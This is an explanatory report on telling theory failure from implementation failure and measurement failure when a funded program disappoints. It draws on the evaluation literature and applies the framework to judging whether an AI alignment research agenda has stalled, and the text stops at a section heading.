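# Theory failure versus implementation failure when a funded program disappoints

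## What theory failure and implementation failure mean

Theory failure and implementation failure are two explanations that evaluators offer when a program disappoints. A program here is any funded set of activities meant to bring about a stated result, such as a job-training scheme or a line of laboratory research. Implementation failure means that the people running the program did not carry out the planned activities, or did not do them well enough or often enough to test the idea behind them. Theory failure means that they carried out the plan but the expected result did not follow, because a causal assumption was wrong. The distinction comes from program evaluation, a branch of applied social science that grew quickly in the United States in the 1960s, when government and foundations were funding new work in health, schooling and welfare and wanted to know whether it helped. Edward Suchman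 and Carol Weiss, two early writers in the field, gave the distinction the form that evaluators still use.

The two explanations call for different responses. If implementation failed, nobody has yet tried the idea, and a better attempt may be worth the money. If the theory failed, a better attempt will probably fail too. The disappointing result alone doesn't show which happened. Huey-Tsyh Chen, another evaluation theorist, made this point about "black box" evaluations, which compare what goes into a program with what comes out and ignore everything between. In *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*, the opening chapter of his 1990 book, Chen listed some possible explanations when such a study finds that a program failed: the theory may be incorrect, the implementation may have gone wrong, the treatment may have been too weak, or the measurement may have been too insensitive to detect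 an effect. The last possibility is measurement failure, in which the evaluation could not have detected success, so its verdict is unsound.

### Suchman's three boxes

The American sociologist Suchman set out the distinction in a 1969 paper, "Evaluating Educational Programs", which Caro (1971) reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research*. He wanted evaluators to find out why a program worked or failed, as well as whether it did, and for that they had to separate the idea of the program from the way its staff carried it out. He pointed out that anyone who asks whether a program works must already have some reason for expecting it to. He wrote that reason as a hypothesis: activity A will attain objective B because it influences process C, which affects whether B occurs.

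Few programs act directly on their final objective. Most try to change something in between and rely on that change to do the rest. Suchman drew this as three boxes in a row, containing the program's activity, the "causal process" and the desired effect. Between the first two he wrote "program failure", meaning that the program could not influence the causal variable. Between the last two he wrote "theory failure", meaning that the theory linking that variable to the objective was invalid. In current terms, the row of boxes is a causal chain, the steps by which a program is supposed to work, and the middle box is the intermediate variable, which the program must change first to reach its result.

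Suchman gave two examples. An evaluation of an obesity clinic can show whether people who attend lose weight, but he left it to medical research to determine whether losing weight makes heart disease less common. If the clinic's patients lose weight but have heart attacks at the same rate as before, then on Suchman's account the clinic has done its job and the medical claim behind it has failed. Likewise, Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children, might succeed in making its pupils more curious, but whether curious children go on to have higher educational aspirations "is a matter of theory". He thought this division of labour probably explained why so few evaluations could show that a program had any direct effect on its ultimate objective.

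Suchman drew a distinction in the text that his diagram leaves out. Just before the diagram, he wrote that an unsuccessful program may have failed to "operationalize" the theory, which is different from failing to run the program. He added that staff can put a program into operation very successfully and still see no change if the theory is wrong "or not adequately translated into action". Suppose the obesity clinic holds every scheduled session, but the sessions are lectures that change nobody's eating. The staff have followed the plan, but the plan translates the theory badly. In the diagram, this clinic counts as a program failure, as does a clinic that never opened. Most of the later confusion over terms comes from giving these two cases the same label.

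### Weiss: activities and responses

Weiss took Suchman's diagram a practical step further by drawing a program's theory in detail and collecting data on every link. She did this in her 1972 book *Evaluation Research* and looked back on it in a 1997 chapter that Rogers (2007) recommended in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. The book's example was a program in which teachers visit their pupils' homes to improve reading. In Weiss's diagram, parent and teacher share their views during the visit, and this conversation can lead to reading achievement by three routes. The teacher may come to understand the family's culture and teach in terms the child finds comfortable. The parents may learn what the school expects and start helping with homework. Or the conversation may uncover a health or emotional problem, and the child gets special help. If reading scores stay flat, an evaluator who has measured each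 step can see how far the process got along each route, which visits and scores alone would not show.

By 1997 Weiss had inspected about thirty studies with some claim to a theoretical basis, and she found that evaluators used "theory" in two senses. Implementation theory concerns how staff carry out the program, and assumes that the desired results will follow if they do so as planned, with enough quality and intensity. Programmatic theory concerns what happens in the recipients between the delivery of a service and the outcome. In Weiss's example, pregnancies fall among women who receive contraceptive counselling. The counselling is the activity rather than the mechanism. The mechanism may be the knowledge the women gain, or the program's existence may weaken a taboo against family planning, or the women may become more assertive with their partners. An evaluation that counts only counselling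 sessions and pregnancies cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

Weiss gave the example of a study of CATCH, a school program meant to reduce children's later risk of heart disease. Its evaluators measured how much of the classroom course teachers completed (dose) and how far teachers modified the activities, which bears on fidelity, or how closely delivery matches the plan. They then related both to the children's dietary knowledge, confidence and intentions. Weiss called this an excellent use of process data but pointed out that the paper did not test the program's theory. CATCH was supposed to work by changing psychosocial factors that lead children to risky habits, and the paper did not examine whether those factors had changed in the way the theory required.

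Rogers found the same gap ten years later. Many organisations that claimed to have adopted program theory were still drawing about five boxes in a line, from inputs to impacts, joined by unlabelled arrows, and many evaluations recorded only whether each step had happened. Such a diagram can help show where a program broke down, but it does little to explain why, because the assumptions behind the arrows aren't written down.

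### Chen: action and change

Chen's version is close to Weiss's, but his terms need some care. His 1990 book separated normative theory, which concerns the goals a program ought to pursue, from causal theory, the assumptions about how it works. His later work divides a program's theory into an action model and a change model. The action model is the plan for which staff will give which services to whom, and in what setting. The change model is the causal account of how those services alter the intermediate variable and, through it, the result.

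An evaluator using the action model compares the planned program with the actual one. *How to develop a theory-driven evaluation design* describes this step for PASSAGE, a program in West Africa on adolescents' sexual and reproductive health. At each of three sites, the evaluators asked what staff had implemented compared with the plan, how they had implemented it, and with what results. This comparison lets an evaluator distinguish theory failure from implementation failure, because a program that departed from its plan is not a test of its theory.

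Prevention researchers use the term "action theory" for something different from Chen's action model. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (2015) defines action theory as the account of how a treatment will affect its mediators, or intermediate variables, and conceptual theory as the account of how the mediators relate to the outcomes. It treats both as parts of the intervention's theory and calls for testing both. A break in Chen's action model therefore means that staff did not deliver the program, while a break in action theory means that they delivered it but the intermediate variable did not respond.

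The prevention researchers' version can be quantified. *Examination of the Relationship between Psychosocial Mediators and Intervention Effects*, a study of a program to prevent HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and pregnancy among middle school students, estimates *a*, the program's effect on an intermediate variable, and *b*, the relation between that variable and the outcome. The effect that passes through the variable is *a* × *b*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the course at Suchman's clinic takes off 4 kilos on average and that each kilo lost cuts a patient's yearly risk of heart disease by 0.1 of a percentage point. The clinic then lowers the risk by 0.4 of a point. The benefit is zero if patients lose no weight, because *a* is zero, or if they lose the 4 kilos but weight turns out to be irrelevant to heart disease, because *b* is zero. Someone who counts only heart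 attacks cannot tell these two cases apart.

Sometimes both links hold. *Exploring What Factors Mediate Treatment Effect* used the same two terms for a trial of back-pain treatment matched to patients' level of risk. Among high-risk patients, the treatment reduced pain-related distress and pain intensity, and these reductions accounted for part of its effect on disability.

### The case between the two failures

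Everyone agrees that a program is an implementation failure if staff never delivered it. They also agree that it is a theory failure if staff delivered it and the intermediate variable changed, but the intended result did not follow. People disagree about a program that staff deliver faithfully but that does not change the intermediate variable, such as a clinic whose patients attend every session and lose no weight.

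Suchman's diagram makes the clinic a program failure. Yet when Weiss summarised Suchman in her 1997 chapter, citing his 1967 book *Evaluative Research*, she defined implementation failure as failure to put the intended activities into operation, and theory failure as failure of the activities to bring about the desired effects. By that definition the clinic is a theory failure, because its activities were in operation. Later definitions mostly follow hers. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial*, about a study of sanitation and infant feeding in Zimbabwe, defines implementation failure as a failure to implement the intervention as designed, which rules out a faithfully delivered program. Implementation science, which studies how proven treatments spread into ordinary practice, has a similar pair of terms. *Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention*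 contrasts "intervention failure", where the treatment is ineffective in its new setting, with "implementation failure", where someone deployed a good treatment incorrectly or weakly. The clinic could be either, depending on whether its sessions count as weak.

*The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter, classifies the same failure in two ways. Its example is a program that gives people seven apples a week to improve their health. If staff deliver the apples and nobody eats them, the chapter's main text attributes the failure to a flaw in the theory of how to engage people, but its summary table lists it as "engagement or adherence failure", separate from theory failure. If people eat the apples but their vitamin C levels do not rise, the table classifies this as theory failure at an early causal link.

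| Usage | Staff did not carry out the plan | Staff carried it out; the intermediate variable did not move | The variable moved; the result did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suchman's diagram, 1969 | Program failure | Program failure | Theory failure |
| Weiss's summary of Suchman, 1997, in Rogers | Implementation failure | Theory failure | Theory failure |
| *Standards of Evidence*, 2015 | Outside the pair of terms | Fault in the action theory | Fault in the conceptual theory |
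| SHINE trial | Implementation failure | Theory failure | Theory failure |
| *The Essence of Program Theory* | Implementation failure | Engagement or adherence failure, or early theory failure | Later theory failure |

This disagreement predates most of these texts. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduced Suchman's diagram and objected to it. They argued that if a program has not influenced the causal process, calling the result "program failure" is not enough, because it also gives grounds for questioning the program's theoretical basis. They cited Suchman's own remark that there must be some theoretical basis for linking a program to its objectives. That basis has to cover the step from activity to causal process as well as the step from causal process to objective.

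In one awkward case they reviewed, 33 organisations and agencies in a Florida county helped develop a program to coordinate services for patients coming home from state mental hospitals. The program was supposed to work by getting patients prompt and continuous care. After two years, researchers compared the county's patients with those of a similar county without coordinated services. In the program county, 71.9% of patients received services from community agencies, against 91.7% in the comparison county, and 36.3% had their first contact within a month of leaving hospital, against 81.3%. More of the program county's patients also returned to hospital, 46.9% against 38.5%. With two counties and no random assignment, other differences between the counties may explain part of these results, but the intermediate variable, prompt and continuous care, plainly did not improve as intended.

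Chatterjee and colleagues suggested that the referral process may have broken down, which would be an implementation failure. They also took the result as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions, which points to theory failure. A paragraph later, they allowed that the policy may not have been implemented in a way that provided all the necessary support. They did not report how much coordinating the coordinators did, so it is hard to tell whether the theory or the implementation failed.

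Both conventions are defensible, but they differ in what "theory" covers. For Suchman it was the scientific claim that the intermediate variable produces the outcome, so a clinic's failure to get patients to lose weight has no bearing on it. For his critics it was every causal assumption in the design, including the assumption that these lectures would change how people eat. A verdict reached under one convention can mislead a reader who holds the other. A funder may take "program failure" to mean that the idea is intact and needs better management, and "theory failure" to mean that the idea should be abandoned. If a clinic's patients lose no weight, that result alone supports neither conclusion, because there may have been too few sessions, the method may have been wrong, or the scales may have been inaccurate. Similarly, in the study of the middle school program, a significant *b* with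 a nonsignificant *a* means that either the program needs stronger strategies for influencing the variable or researchers need to measure the variable more accurately.

The rest of this report therefore refers to this case as an "unmoved intermediate variable." The term describes what an evaluator observed without assuming a cause. Further inquiry may show that the cause was an implementation failure (such as too small a dose), a theory failure (activities of this kind do not affect the variable at all), or a faulty measuring instrument.

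### An alignment agenda as a causal chain

The same scheme applies to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A funded alignment agenda, meaning a line of research that pursues one idea for achieving this, is a program like any other. It can be broken into small steps, as Weiss did for a job-training program in her 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*. Training must be available in places young people can reach. They must hear of it, sign up and attend regularly. Trainers must teach marketable skills, and the trainees must learn them and then look for work. Jobs must exist in the trades taught, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Each step can fail, and Weiss thought this helped to explain why the benefits of job training are usually so small. A San Diego program that policy circles hailed as a great success had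 raised employment by about 6 percent over the control group after two years, and some of that difference had faded by the fifth.

An alignment agenda has a shorter chain, at least in outline: money and staff support research, the research produces a method with a claimed property, developers use the method, and risk falls.

1. The delivery link runs from money and staff to research. It holds if the funder pays, the team hires people who can do the work, and they do the work the agenda called for.
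2. The property link runs from research to a method with the claimed property. The property might be that a training technique keeps a model honest, or that a tool reveals what a model is computing. It holds if the method really has it.
3. The adoption link runs from the method to use by developers. It holds if the companies that build AI systems take the method up for the systems that matter.
4. The risk link runs from use to lower risk. It holds if the systems are safer for it.

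The claimed property is the intermediate variable, since the research must achieve it before anything further along can happen. If the delivery link breaks, that is implementation failure. If the risk link breaks after the other three have held, that is theory failure under every definition in the table. If the property link breaks, meaning that competent people did the planned research and the method lacks the property, the intermediate variable has not moved.

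This middle case matters more for alignment agendas than for Suchman's clinic. The clinic's bold claim was the medical one, about weight and heart disease, and helping people lose weight was the program's ordinary business. An alignment agenda's bold claim is usually that a method of this kind can have the property at all. If it can, it is easier to see why developers might want it. Following Suchman and labeling every break in the property link as program failure would therefore protect the agenda's central idea from almost any result its own research could produce. But labeling every such break as theory failure would reject the idea after a single attempt, perhaps an underfunded one. Most arguments about stalled agendas are likely to be about this link.

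The links beyond it depend on people the researchers do not control, much as Weiss's trainees depended on employers. Developers may decline a working method because it is slow or expensive, or because a competitor does without it. The risk link also depends on having identified the right cause. Weiss noted that her job-training program assumed young people were out of work because they lacked skills and good habits, when the cause might have been a shortage of jobs. An alignment agenda likewise assumes that the danger comes from the fault its method corrects. If the larger danger is people deliberately misusing AI systems that work as designed, a method that makes those systems more obedient could succeed at every earlier link and leave total risk about the same.

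Each link in a real agenda needs splitting further, as Weiss split hers. The property link usually contains at least two steps. The method has to show the property in the small models researchers have the resources to test, and it has to keep the property in the largest models developers build. An agenda can get past the first step and fail at the second, and a funder who has written down only "develop the method" can't tell where it stopped.

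## Check that the program has failed

A funder should confirm that a program failed before asking which link in its causal chain broke. Evaluators sometimes report a failure when the program worked. Anyone who skips this check will probably still find something to blame, because in nearly every program staff depart from the plan and some assumption is doubtful. If the obesity clinic's patients lost weight but the scales failed to record it, an investigator could still plausibly blame dull lectures.

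The usual warning sign is a null result, meaning that the evaluators could not distinguish the program's effect from zero. A useful program can also produce a null result if the study has too few people, the outcome measure is crude, the comparison group received much the same thing, or the evaluators measured outcomes before the effect had time to appear.

### Stame's third failure

Nicoletta Stame, an evaluation theorist at Sapienza University in Rome, gave this possibility the same standing as the other two in her 2010 article "What Doesn't Work? Three Failures, Many Answers". She distinguishes failures of program theory, implementation and methodology. Methodology failure is slightly broader than measurement failure because it includes choosing a method that doesn't suit the program.

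*Evaluation and learning in the current crisis* (Stame, 2012), a conference lecture, argues with the evidence-based policy movement, whose supporters wanted governments to fund whatever passed rigorous trials. In Stame's account, the movement answered an older verdict that "nothing works" by proposing to use more robust methods, find out what does work and scale it up. She asked, "Only methodology failures?" She seems to have worried that people who blame past disappointments on weak methods will stop asking about theory and delivery. She also thought that randomised trials, the movement's preferred method, suit only programs with simple causes, stable settings, uniform delivery and many participants, which rules out most programs. And she argued that an evaluator who tries to credit an effect to one intervention alone is more likely to find failure, because effects usually come from the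 intervention together with its setting and other policies.

Stame's 2010 article recommends looking for rival explanations. *Counter-factuals and counter-theories* (2010), a blog post on aid evaluation, reproduces the passage. Stame takes up Robert Yin's comparison of evaluators with detectives and journalists, who pick the most compelling explanations and then collect evidence that could support or refute each. She thought Yin had missed that rival explanations can also come from the several theories people may hold about how the same program works.

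The blogger's own case shows that a favourable verdict needs the same check. He had helped survey a savings and credit program in Ha Tinh province, Vietnam, in 1997 and again in 2006. Poverty had fallen most among households that belonged throughout and least among those that never joined. But the program had picked poor households, which tend to have many young children. By 2006 those children were old enough to work, so the families might have become better off without credit. Family records could probably have shown which explanation was right, but the organisations involved had little interest and he never checked.

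The weakness of Stame's third category, measurement failure, is that anyone whose program fails can claim it. Peter Rossi was an American sociologist who spent decades evaluating social programs. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, Rossi (1987) described a "revisionist" school of evaluators who found it hard to accept that most programs showed no effect and concluded that the methods must be defective. He accepted some of their complaints about rigid quantitative work, but he found their alternatives vaguer and no better protected against error. A claim of measurement failure should therefore name a specific flaw in the method and show that it was large enough to hide the effect.

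### Flaws that can hide an effect

Two economists drew up a catalogue of such flaws from the record of social experiments. Greenberg and Barnow (2014), in *Flaws in Evaluations of Social Programs*, describe eight flaws in four groups:

- Imprecise estimates, because few people enrolled or because the design called for too few.
- Biased estimates, because staff did not randomise properly, because members of the control group got into the program, or because people dropped out before the follow-up.
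- Estimates of the wrong thing, because staff did not deliver the planned treatment or did not explain it to participants.
- A weakened design, because officials, staff or the public resisted the experiment.

In an earlier draft, *Flawed Social Experiments*, Greenberg and Barnow (2013) wrote that an experiment has not failed just because it finds no impact. It has failed if it cannot validly test the hypothesis. By this definition, a sound experiment that finds no impact from an ineffective program has succeeded.

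The flaws in the third group are mostly implementation failures in the terms used here, and an accurate evaluation will record them as no effect. In Maryland's Primary Prevention Initiative, parents lost part of their welfare payment if their children missed school, medical check-ups or immunisations. When researchers telephoned more than 200 of the parents, over 80 percent could not identify the requirements. The estimate that the program barely affected attendance or immunisation may well be right for the program as the state ran it, but it is weak evidence of what informed parents would have done.

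Sample size is the easiest flaw to check, because the check is arithmetic. Under the usual conventions (a 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest effect that a simple two-group experiment can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and a standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals vary. Greenberg and Barnow mention an experiment with 106 people in the treatment group and 130 in the control group. The formula gives 0.37. If the researchers can explain a third of the variation in the outcome from facts they already hold about the participants, the figure drops to 0.30.

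Those are large effects for a social program. Among the successes, Rossi cited a review of psychotherapy studies which found that patients improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than untreated people. An experiment with groups of 106 and 130 people would miss an effect of that size more than a quarter of the time, and an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation nearly nine times in ten. Small experiments are common. Of 143 social experiments completed between 1962 and 1996, half had fewer than 1,000 participants.

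A null result should be judged by which effects it rules out. Suppose the experiment above yields an estimate of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.21 to 0.31. That range includes moderate harm and a benefit nearly as large as psychotherapy's, so a funder who would have been happy with 0.2 has learned almost nothing. An interval from −0.03 to 0.13 would have ruled out 0.2, and the funder could conclude that the program had fallen short.

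Brown (2020), in *The Evolving Art of Program Evaluation*, considers misreading such results one of the more serious errors in his field, because effective programs are hard to find and evaluators can reject one because a study was too small. He would increase the sample where possible. Where that isn't enough, he would look at the theory behind the program, the pattern across all the estimates and the evidence on delivery. In his example, a program tries to reduce hospital stays by getting patients to see their doctors more often. If stays fall by a sizeable but statistically insignificant amount while total spending falls significantly, the program may well have worked. But if all of the savings come from fewer office visits, the estimate is probably due to chance or a bad comparison group, since the program was meant to increase office visits.

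Errors in the outcome measure can be harder to notice. Many American welfare experiments take earnings from state unemployment insurance records, which leave out people who move to another state or work for themselves. A program that helped its members start small businesses could appear in those records to have lowered their earnings. Surveys lose people who stop answering. A small demonstration in Columbus, Ohio, started with 140 parents and interviewed 24 of them at follow-up. Measurement errors can also make a program look better than it was. In a British employment scheme, people who answered the survey showed markedly larger earnings gains than the full sample did in administrative records.

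A program can also appear to fail because people in the comparison group received it too. At one site of an American trial of alternative high schools, 39 percent of the control students ended up attending those schools, which shrinks the measured difference however effective the schools are.

The timing of an evaluation matters because effects don't all arrive at a steady rate. Stame, drawing on the development researcher Michael Woolcock, mentioned programs that follow a J curve, where things get worse before they improve, and programs that follow a step, with slow uptake and then a rapid rise. An evaluator who measures either one early will see failure. Rossi noted in 1987 that Head Start was beginning to show some benefits after many years of equivocal findings. Results can also get worse with time, as in the San Diego job program, whose gains had partly faded by the fifth year. The safest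 course is to work out from the causal chain, before any data come in, the earliest date the result could appear, and to withhold a final verdict until then.

### How often programs fail

A funder who finds no flaw in the evaluation still has to decide how surprised to be by a disappointing result. The usual reference is Rossi's "iron law", that the "expected value of any net impact assessment" of a large social program "is zero". Net impact is the difference the program makes beyond what would have happened anyway. Under his "stainless steel law", the better designed a study is, the more likely it is to find zero net impact. He thought this second law was the sturdier one, because weaker designs often credit a program with improvements its clients would have made anyway.

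Rossi first asked whether the evaluations were at fault, concluded that most of the findings of zero effect were real, and looked for the cause in the programs. He sorted the faults into three kinds, the first two of which are theory failures in the terms used here. In the first, the designers misunderstand the problem. Many prison rehabilitation schemes assumed that criminality was a personality disorder, but shifts in the population's personality do not explain why crime rates rise and fall. In the second, the designers understand the problem but translate that understanding badly into a program. A housing experiment offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing, but few moved, because moving cost money and many families were content where they were.

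The third kind is faulty implementation, which Rossi took to include too small a dose. In Houston, police officers telephoned recent crime victims to ask how they were doing and offer help. Over a year they reached about 230 people. Most were victims of property theft who wanted their belongings back, and the officers could do almost nothing about that. Rossi judged the treatment "essentially zero".

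He thought the second and third kinds were the most common in many fields, but admitted that they are hard to tell apart unless someone has delivered the program correctly at least once. Researchers in Baltimore had done this with a program that gave released prisoners three months of small support payments, and re-arrests fell by 8 percent. When state employment agencies ran the program in Texas and Georgia, the reduction disappeared. The agencies had made the payments conditional on being unemployed, as with ordinary unemployment benefit, which discouraged people from finding work. Without the Baltimore result, an evaluator might have concluded that cash payments don't reduce re-arrests.

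More recent evidence is similar. Liebman (2024), in the Vital City article *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*, cites a review by Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill. About fourteen years earlier, they had looked at what were then the ten most recent randomised trials of large federal social programs. Nine found weak or no positive effects, and one found effects that were "meaningful, though modest". Liebman runs a Harvard laboratory that helps governments improve how they deliver services, so he has reason to favour the implementation explanation. But he also notes that some of the most admired programs had effects near zero even when they were delivered carefully, including the Camden Coalition's intensive care management for the heaviest users of health care and South Carolina's expansion of Nurse Family Partnership. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site run by people who review such trials professionally,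 reports a similar pattern in medicine and business.

Rossi (2003), in *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, disowned his laws of evaluation as he had stated them. He wrote that they gave the false impression of resting on data, when he had never done a count. He still believed that most impact assessments find little or nothing, but he now knew of many good ones that found substantial effects. He also thought that most evaluations were too poor to be credible, so the worth of many programs was unknown, but he insisted that this did not make the programs worthless. Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, describes the laws as a humorous overstatement.

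Success rates also depend heavily on who scores the programs. When Britain's aid ministry reviewed its own project completion reports for 2000 to 2005, it rated 68 percent of projects as completely or largely achieving their goals. The Ha Tinh blogger, who reported those figures, quoted an anonymous correspondent who had felt pressure to give a project the higher mark. Aid projects seem unlikely to succeed so much more often than American social programs, so self-assessment probably explains much of the difference.

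The reasoning should start from a base rate, the chance that the program works before looking at the evaluation. Suppose, with invented figures, that one program in ten works, that a strong evaluation detects 80 percent of the working ones, and that 5 percent of useless programs pass by luck. After a null result, the chance that the program works drops from 10 percent to about 2. If the evaluation is small and detects only 30 percent of working programs, the chance drops only to about 8 percent, so nearly all of the pessimism comes from the base rate. Someone who began at even odds would end at about 17 percent after the strong evaluation and 42 percent after the weak one.

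So a low base rate justifies doubt about any untested program, and extra doubt about a very positive result from a weak study. It doesn't help to decide between theory failure and implementation failure, since both produced the zero effects Rossi described. It also doesn't carry over to research. Rossi's impression and Baron and Sawhill's count both concerned large public programs, which evaluators compared with whatever services people would otherwise have received, so nine in ten is not an estimate of how often alignment agendas fail.

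### An early verdict: small high schools

From about 2000 the Gates Foundation spent large sums on creating small high schools in the United States, some by breaking up big schools and some by opening new ones. The idea was that adults in a school of a few hundred would know every student and fewer students would drop out. In late 2008 the foundation moved its education money towards teaching and standards. Bill Gates wrote in his annual letter of January 2009 that many of the schools had not improved achievement in any significant way. He attributed this mostly to schools that had not made radical changes, such as letting the principal choose the teachers, and said the foundation had done better with new schools than with existing ones.

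New York City had meanwhile opened more than a hundred small high schools, many with the Gates Foundation's support and mostly in poor neighbourhoods where large schools were closing. Many had more applicants than places, and the city's admissions system chose at random among otherwise equal applicants. MDRC, a research organisation, used those lotteries as an experiment in a study that the foundation also funded. Its first report, in June 2010, found that about 69 percent of the small schools' students graduated within four years, against about 62 percent of comparable students who had lost a lottery and mostly gone elsewhere. Later reports, with more year groups, put the gain at around 9 percentage points and found that more of the small schools' students went on to college.

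Timing explains part of the contradiction. The first students in MDRC's lotteries entered high school in 2004 and were due to graduate in the summer of 2008. When the foundation changed course a few months later, nobody had yet published a lottery-based estimate of the schools' effect on graduation, one of the main outcomes they were meant to improve.

MDRC's findings do not prove that the foundation was wrong about the rest of its portfolio. New York's schools were new, with new principals and staff, while Gates's complaint was chiefly about old schools that had kept their old practices. The lotteries cover only schools popular enough to turn applicants away, and they can't separate the effect of a school's size from the effect of its being new. Given the evidence available in 2008, a fair verdict might have been that converting existing schools had disappointed and that the best test of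 the new ones was still under way, but many people concluded that small schools don't work.

### What "stalled" can mean for an alignment agenda

Alignment agendas seldom get an evaluation of that kind. Usually, fewer papers come out, staff move to other projects, and people begin to say that the agenda has stalled. "Stalled" can describe several different situations, and confirming each one requires different records.

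| What happened | Record that would establish it | What people may confuse it with |
|---|---|---|
| No result | The planned experiments, set against papers, code and grant reports, plus the team's word that it never ran the decisive test | A negative result |
| Negative result | A report of a test of the claimed property itself, large enough to detect it, with the method run as planned | A failed test of a weak early version |
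| Slower than promised | A dated milestone from the proposal and the date on which the team reached it, or now expects to | No result |
| No transfer to current models | The same test on the older models and on current ones, with the old result reproduced | An original result that was never sound |
| Overtaken by another method | A direct comparison on the same task at equal cost | A negative result |

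The first two rows are hard to tell apart from outside the team. Researchers in most fields publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, so an agenda with few publications may have produced several negative results that nobody wrote up. Asking the team is often the only way to find out, and a funder can require the team to answer in a final report.

A published negative result needs the same power calculation as a social experiment. Suppose researchers test an oversight method by having human judges answer 50 questions with it and other judges answer 50 different questions without it, and about half of all the answers are right. By the usual conventions, this experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more, so a method that raised accuracy from 50 to 60 percent would usually produce a null result. With 500 questions on each side, the smallest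 detectable difference is about 9 points.

Slow progress is a failure only if it means missing a deadline that matters. An agenda two years behind its proposal may be doing well, but if its method has to be ready before developers build a certain kind of system, a two-year delay could be decisive. Applicants should state in the proposal whether such a deadline exists.

Among the explanations Liebman lists for a null result from a program that once looked good are that the world has changed and that the program never worked, with earlier evaluators having picked out a few lucky findings. The same two explanations apply when a method that seemed to work on an older model does nothing on a new one, so the original result deserves suspicion too. Rerunning the old experiment on the old model is the simplest way to choose between them, but it's easy to skip because people have lost interest in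 the old model.

An agenda may deliver everything it promised and still be outperformed by another method. Liebman proposes that trials of social programs should nearly always include a group that receives the program's cost in cash, since a program can beat doing nothing and still be a poor use of the money. Alignment researchers can similarly include the cheapest obvious alternative, such as plain instructions to the model, in every comparison. If the agenda's method loses to that alternative, that is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that the agenda's causal idea was false.

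Progress on a proxy metric does not move an agenda out of any of these rows. A proxy metric is used in place of the claimed property because it is easier to measure, as when researchers score sparse autoencoders (tools for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts) on how accurately they rebuild that activity. The clinic's equivalent is attendance, which can double while nobody loses weight. A proxy counts as evidence only if someone has shown that the property improves when the proxy does. Even then, the link may weaken once researchers start working to raise the score, because they will find ways to raise it without improving the property. It is also a mistake to call an agenda stalled because its proxy has stopped improving. The score may have reached its ceiling, or the team may have stopped trying to raise it so they could work on the property.

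## Measure whether the program was carried out

Once a funder has confirmed that a program fell short, the easiest explanation to check is that it was barely carried out. "On the Risk of Appraising Non-Events in Program Evaluation", a short 1973 article by the American education researchers W. W. Charters and J. E. Jones, addresses this problem. Suppose a school district announces a new teaching method, and an evaluator finds no difference between pupils in the schools that adopted it and pupils elsewhere. If teachers in the adopting schools went on teaching as before, the evaluator has compared two groups of schools with ordinary teaching and learned nothing about the new method.

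Charters and Jones distinguished four levels at which a school program can exist: officials commit to it, the school changes its timetable or staffing for it, teachers change what they do, and pupils spend their lessons differently. A program can exist at the first level and be missing from the last, and an evaluator who reads only official documents won't notice.

"Avoiding Type III Error in Program Evaluation" (Dobson and Cook, 1980) defines type III error as evaluating a program that staff never delivered, or delivered so inadequately that the result can't show whether the program works. The name follows the statistical terms type I error, finding an effect that isn't there, and type II error, missing one that is. The article draws on a field experiment, which *Program implementation and evaluation results* (Rezmovic, 1982) re-examined for the same error. Type III error is as convenient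 an explanation as measurement failure for anyone who ran the program, so other people should be able to check the claim with this kind of re-examination.

An evaluation that doesn't check whether the program was carried out can also credit its design with a success it didn't produce. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008), a review of prevention and health programs for young people, points out that a good result can come from something very different from what the designers intended.

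Two different errors have similar labels, so readers should check which one a writer means. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, defined an "error of the third kind" as the probability of running the wrong experiment when one should have run the right one. Researchers would make this error if a town's heart attacks came mostly from smoking and they ran a flawless trial of an obesity clinic there. They would make Dobson and Cook's error if the clinic never opened and they compared its supposed patients with other people anyway. The first error calls for a different experiment, and the second for opening the clinic.

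### Five things to measure

Durlak and DuPre counted eight aspects of implementation. Five of them matter most for a diagnosis:

- Fidelity, at the obesity clinic, is whether the sessions covered the planned material.
- Dose is the number of sessions staff held, such as 8 out of 12.
- Quality is how well they delivered it. A nurse can cover every topic on the list and leave patients confused.
- Reach is the share of eligible people who took part, and how typical they were. Durlak and DuPre imagine a program for all the parents in a diverse community that keeps fewer than 5 percent of them, nearly all white and well-off.
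- Contrast is the difference between what the program group received and what the comparison group received.

A program can do well on some aspects of implementation and poorly on others. Early Risers, a prevention program with separate parts for children and families, had acceptable fidelity and quality, but fewer people took part than its staff wanted. Differences in reach affected the outcomes, but differences in fidelity and quality did not. Yet 41 of the 59 studies that Durlak and DuPre examined individually had measured only one aspect of implementation, usually fidelity or dose.

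Some frameworks define fidelity more broadly. *Fidelity of intervention delivery in psychosocial and behavioural programs*, a recent guideline, cites one that also covers study design, staff training, whether participants took in the treatment (receipt) and whether they used it in their lives (enactment). Receipt and enactment are worth recording, but a diagnosis should keep them separate from fidelity. At the clinic, enactment means that patients eat differently, which is part of what the sessions were meant to cause. An evaluator who counts it as fidelity will blame implementation almost every time an intermediate variable doesn't change, and will never test the assumption that sessions of this kind change people's eating.

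People tend to forget contrast because measuring it requires data on people outside the program. Durlak and DuPre say evaluators of school programs often assume the comparison group receives nothing, which is almost never true. In child psychotherapy, studies that compared one treatment with another found effects about half as large as those that compared treatment with no treatment. MDRC's *The Central Role of Implementation Research in Understanding Treatment Contrast* adds that contrast determines which question a study can answer. If the comparison group can get similar help elsewhere, the study estimates how much better the new program is than that help.

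### The index of achieved relative strength

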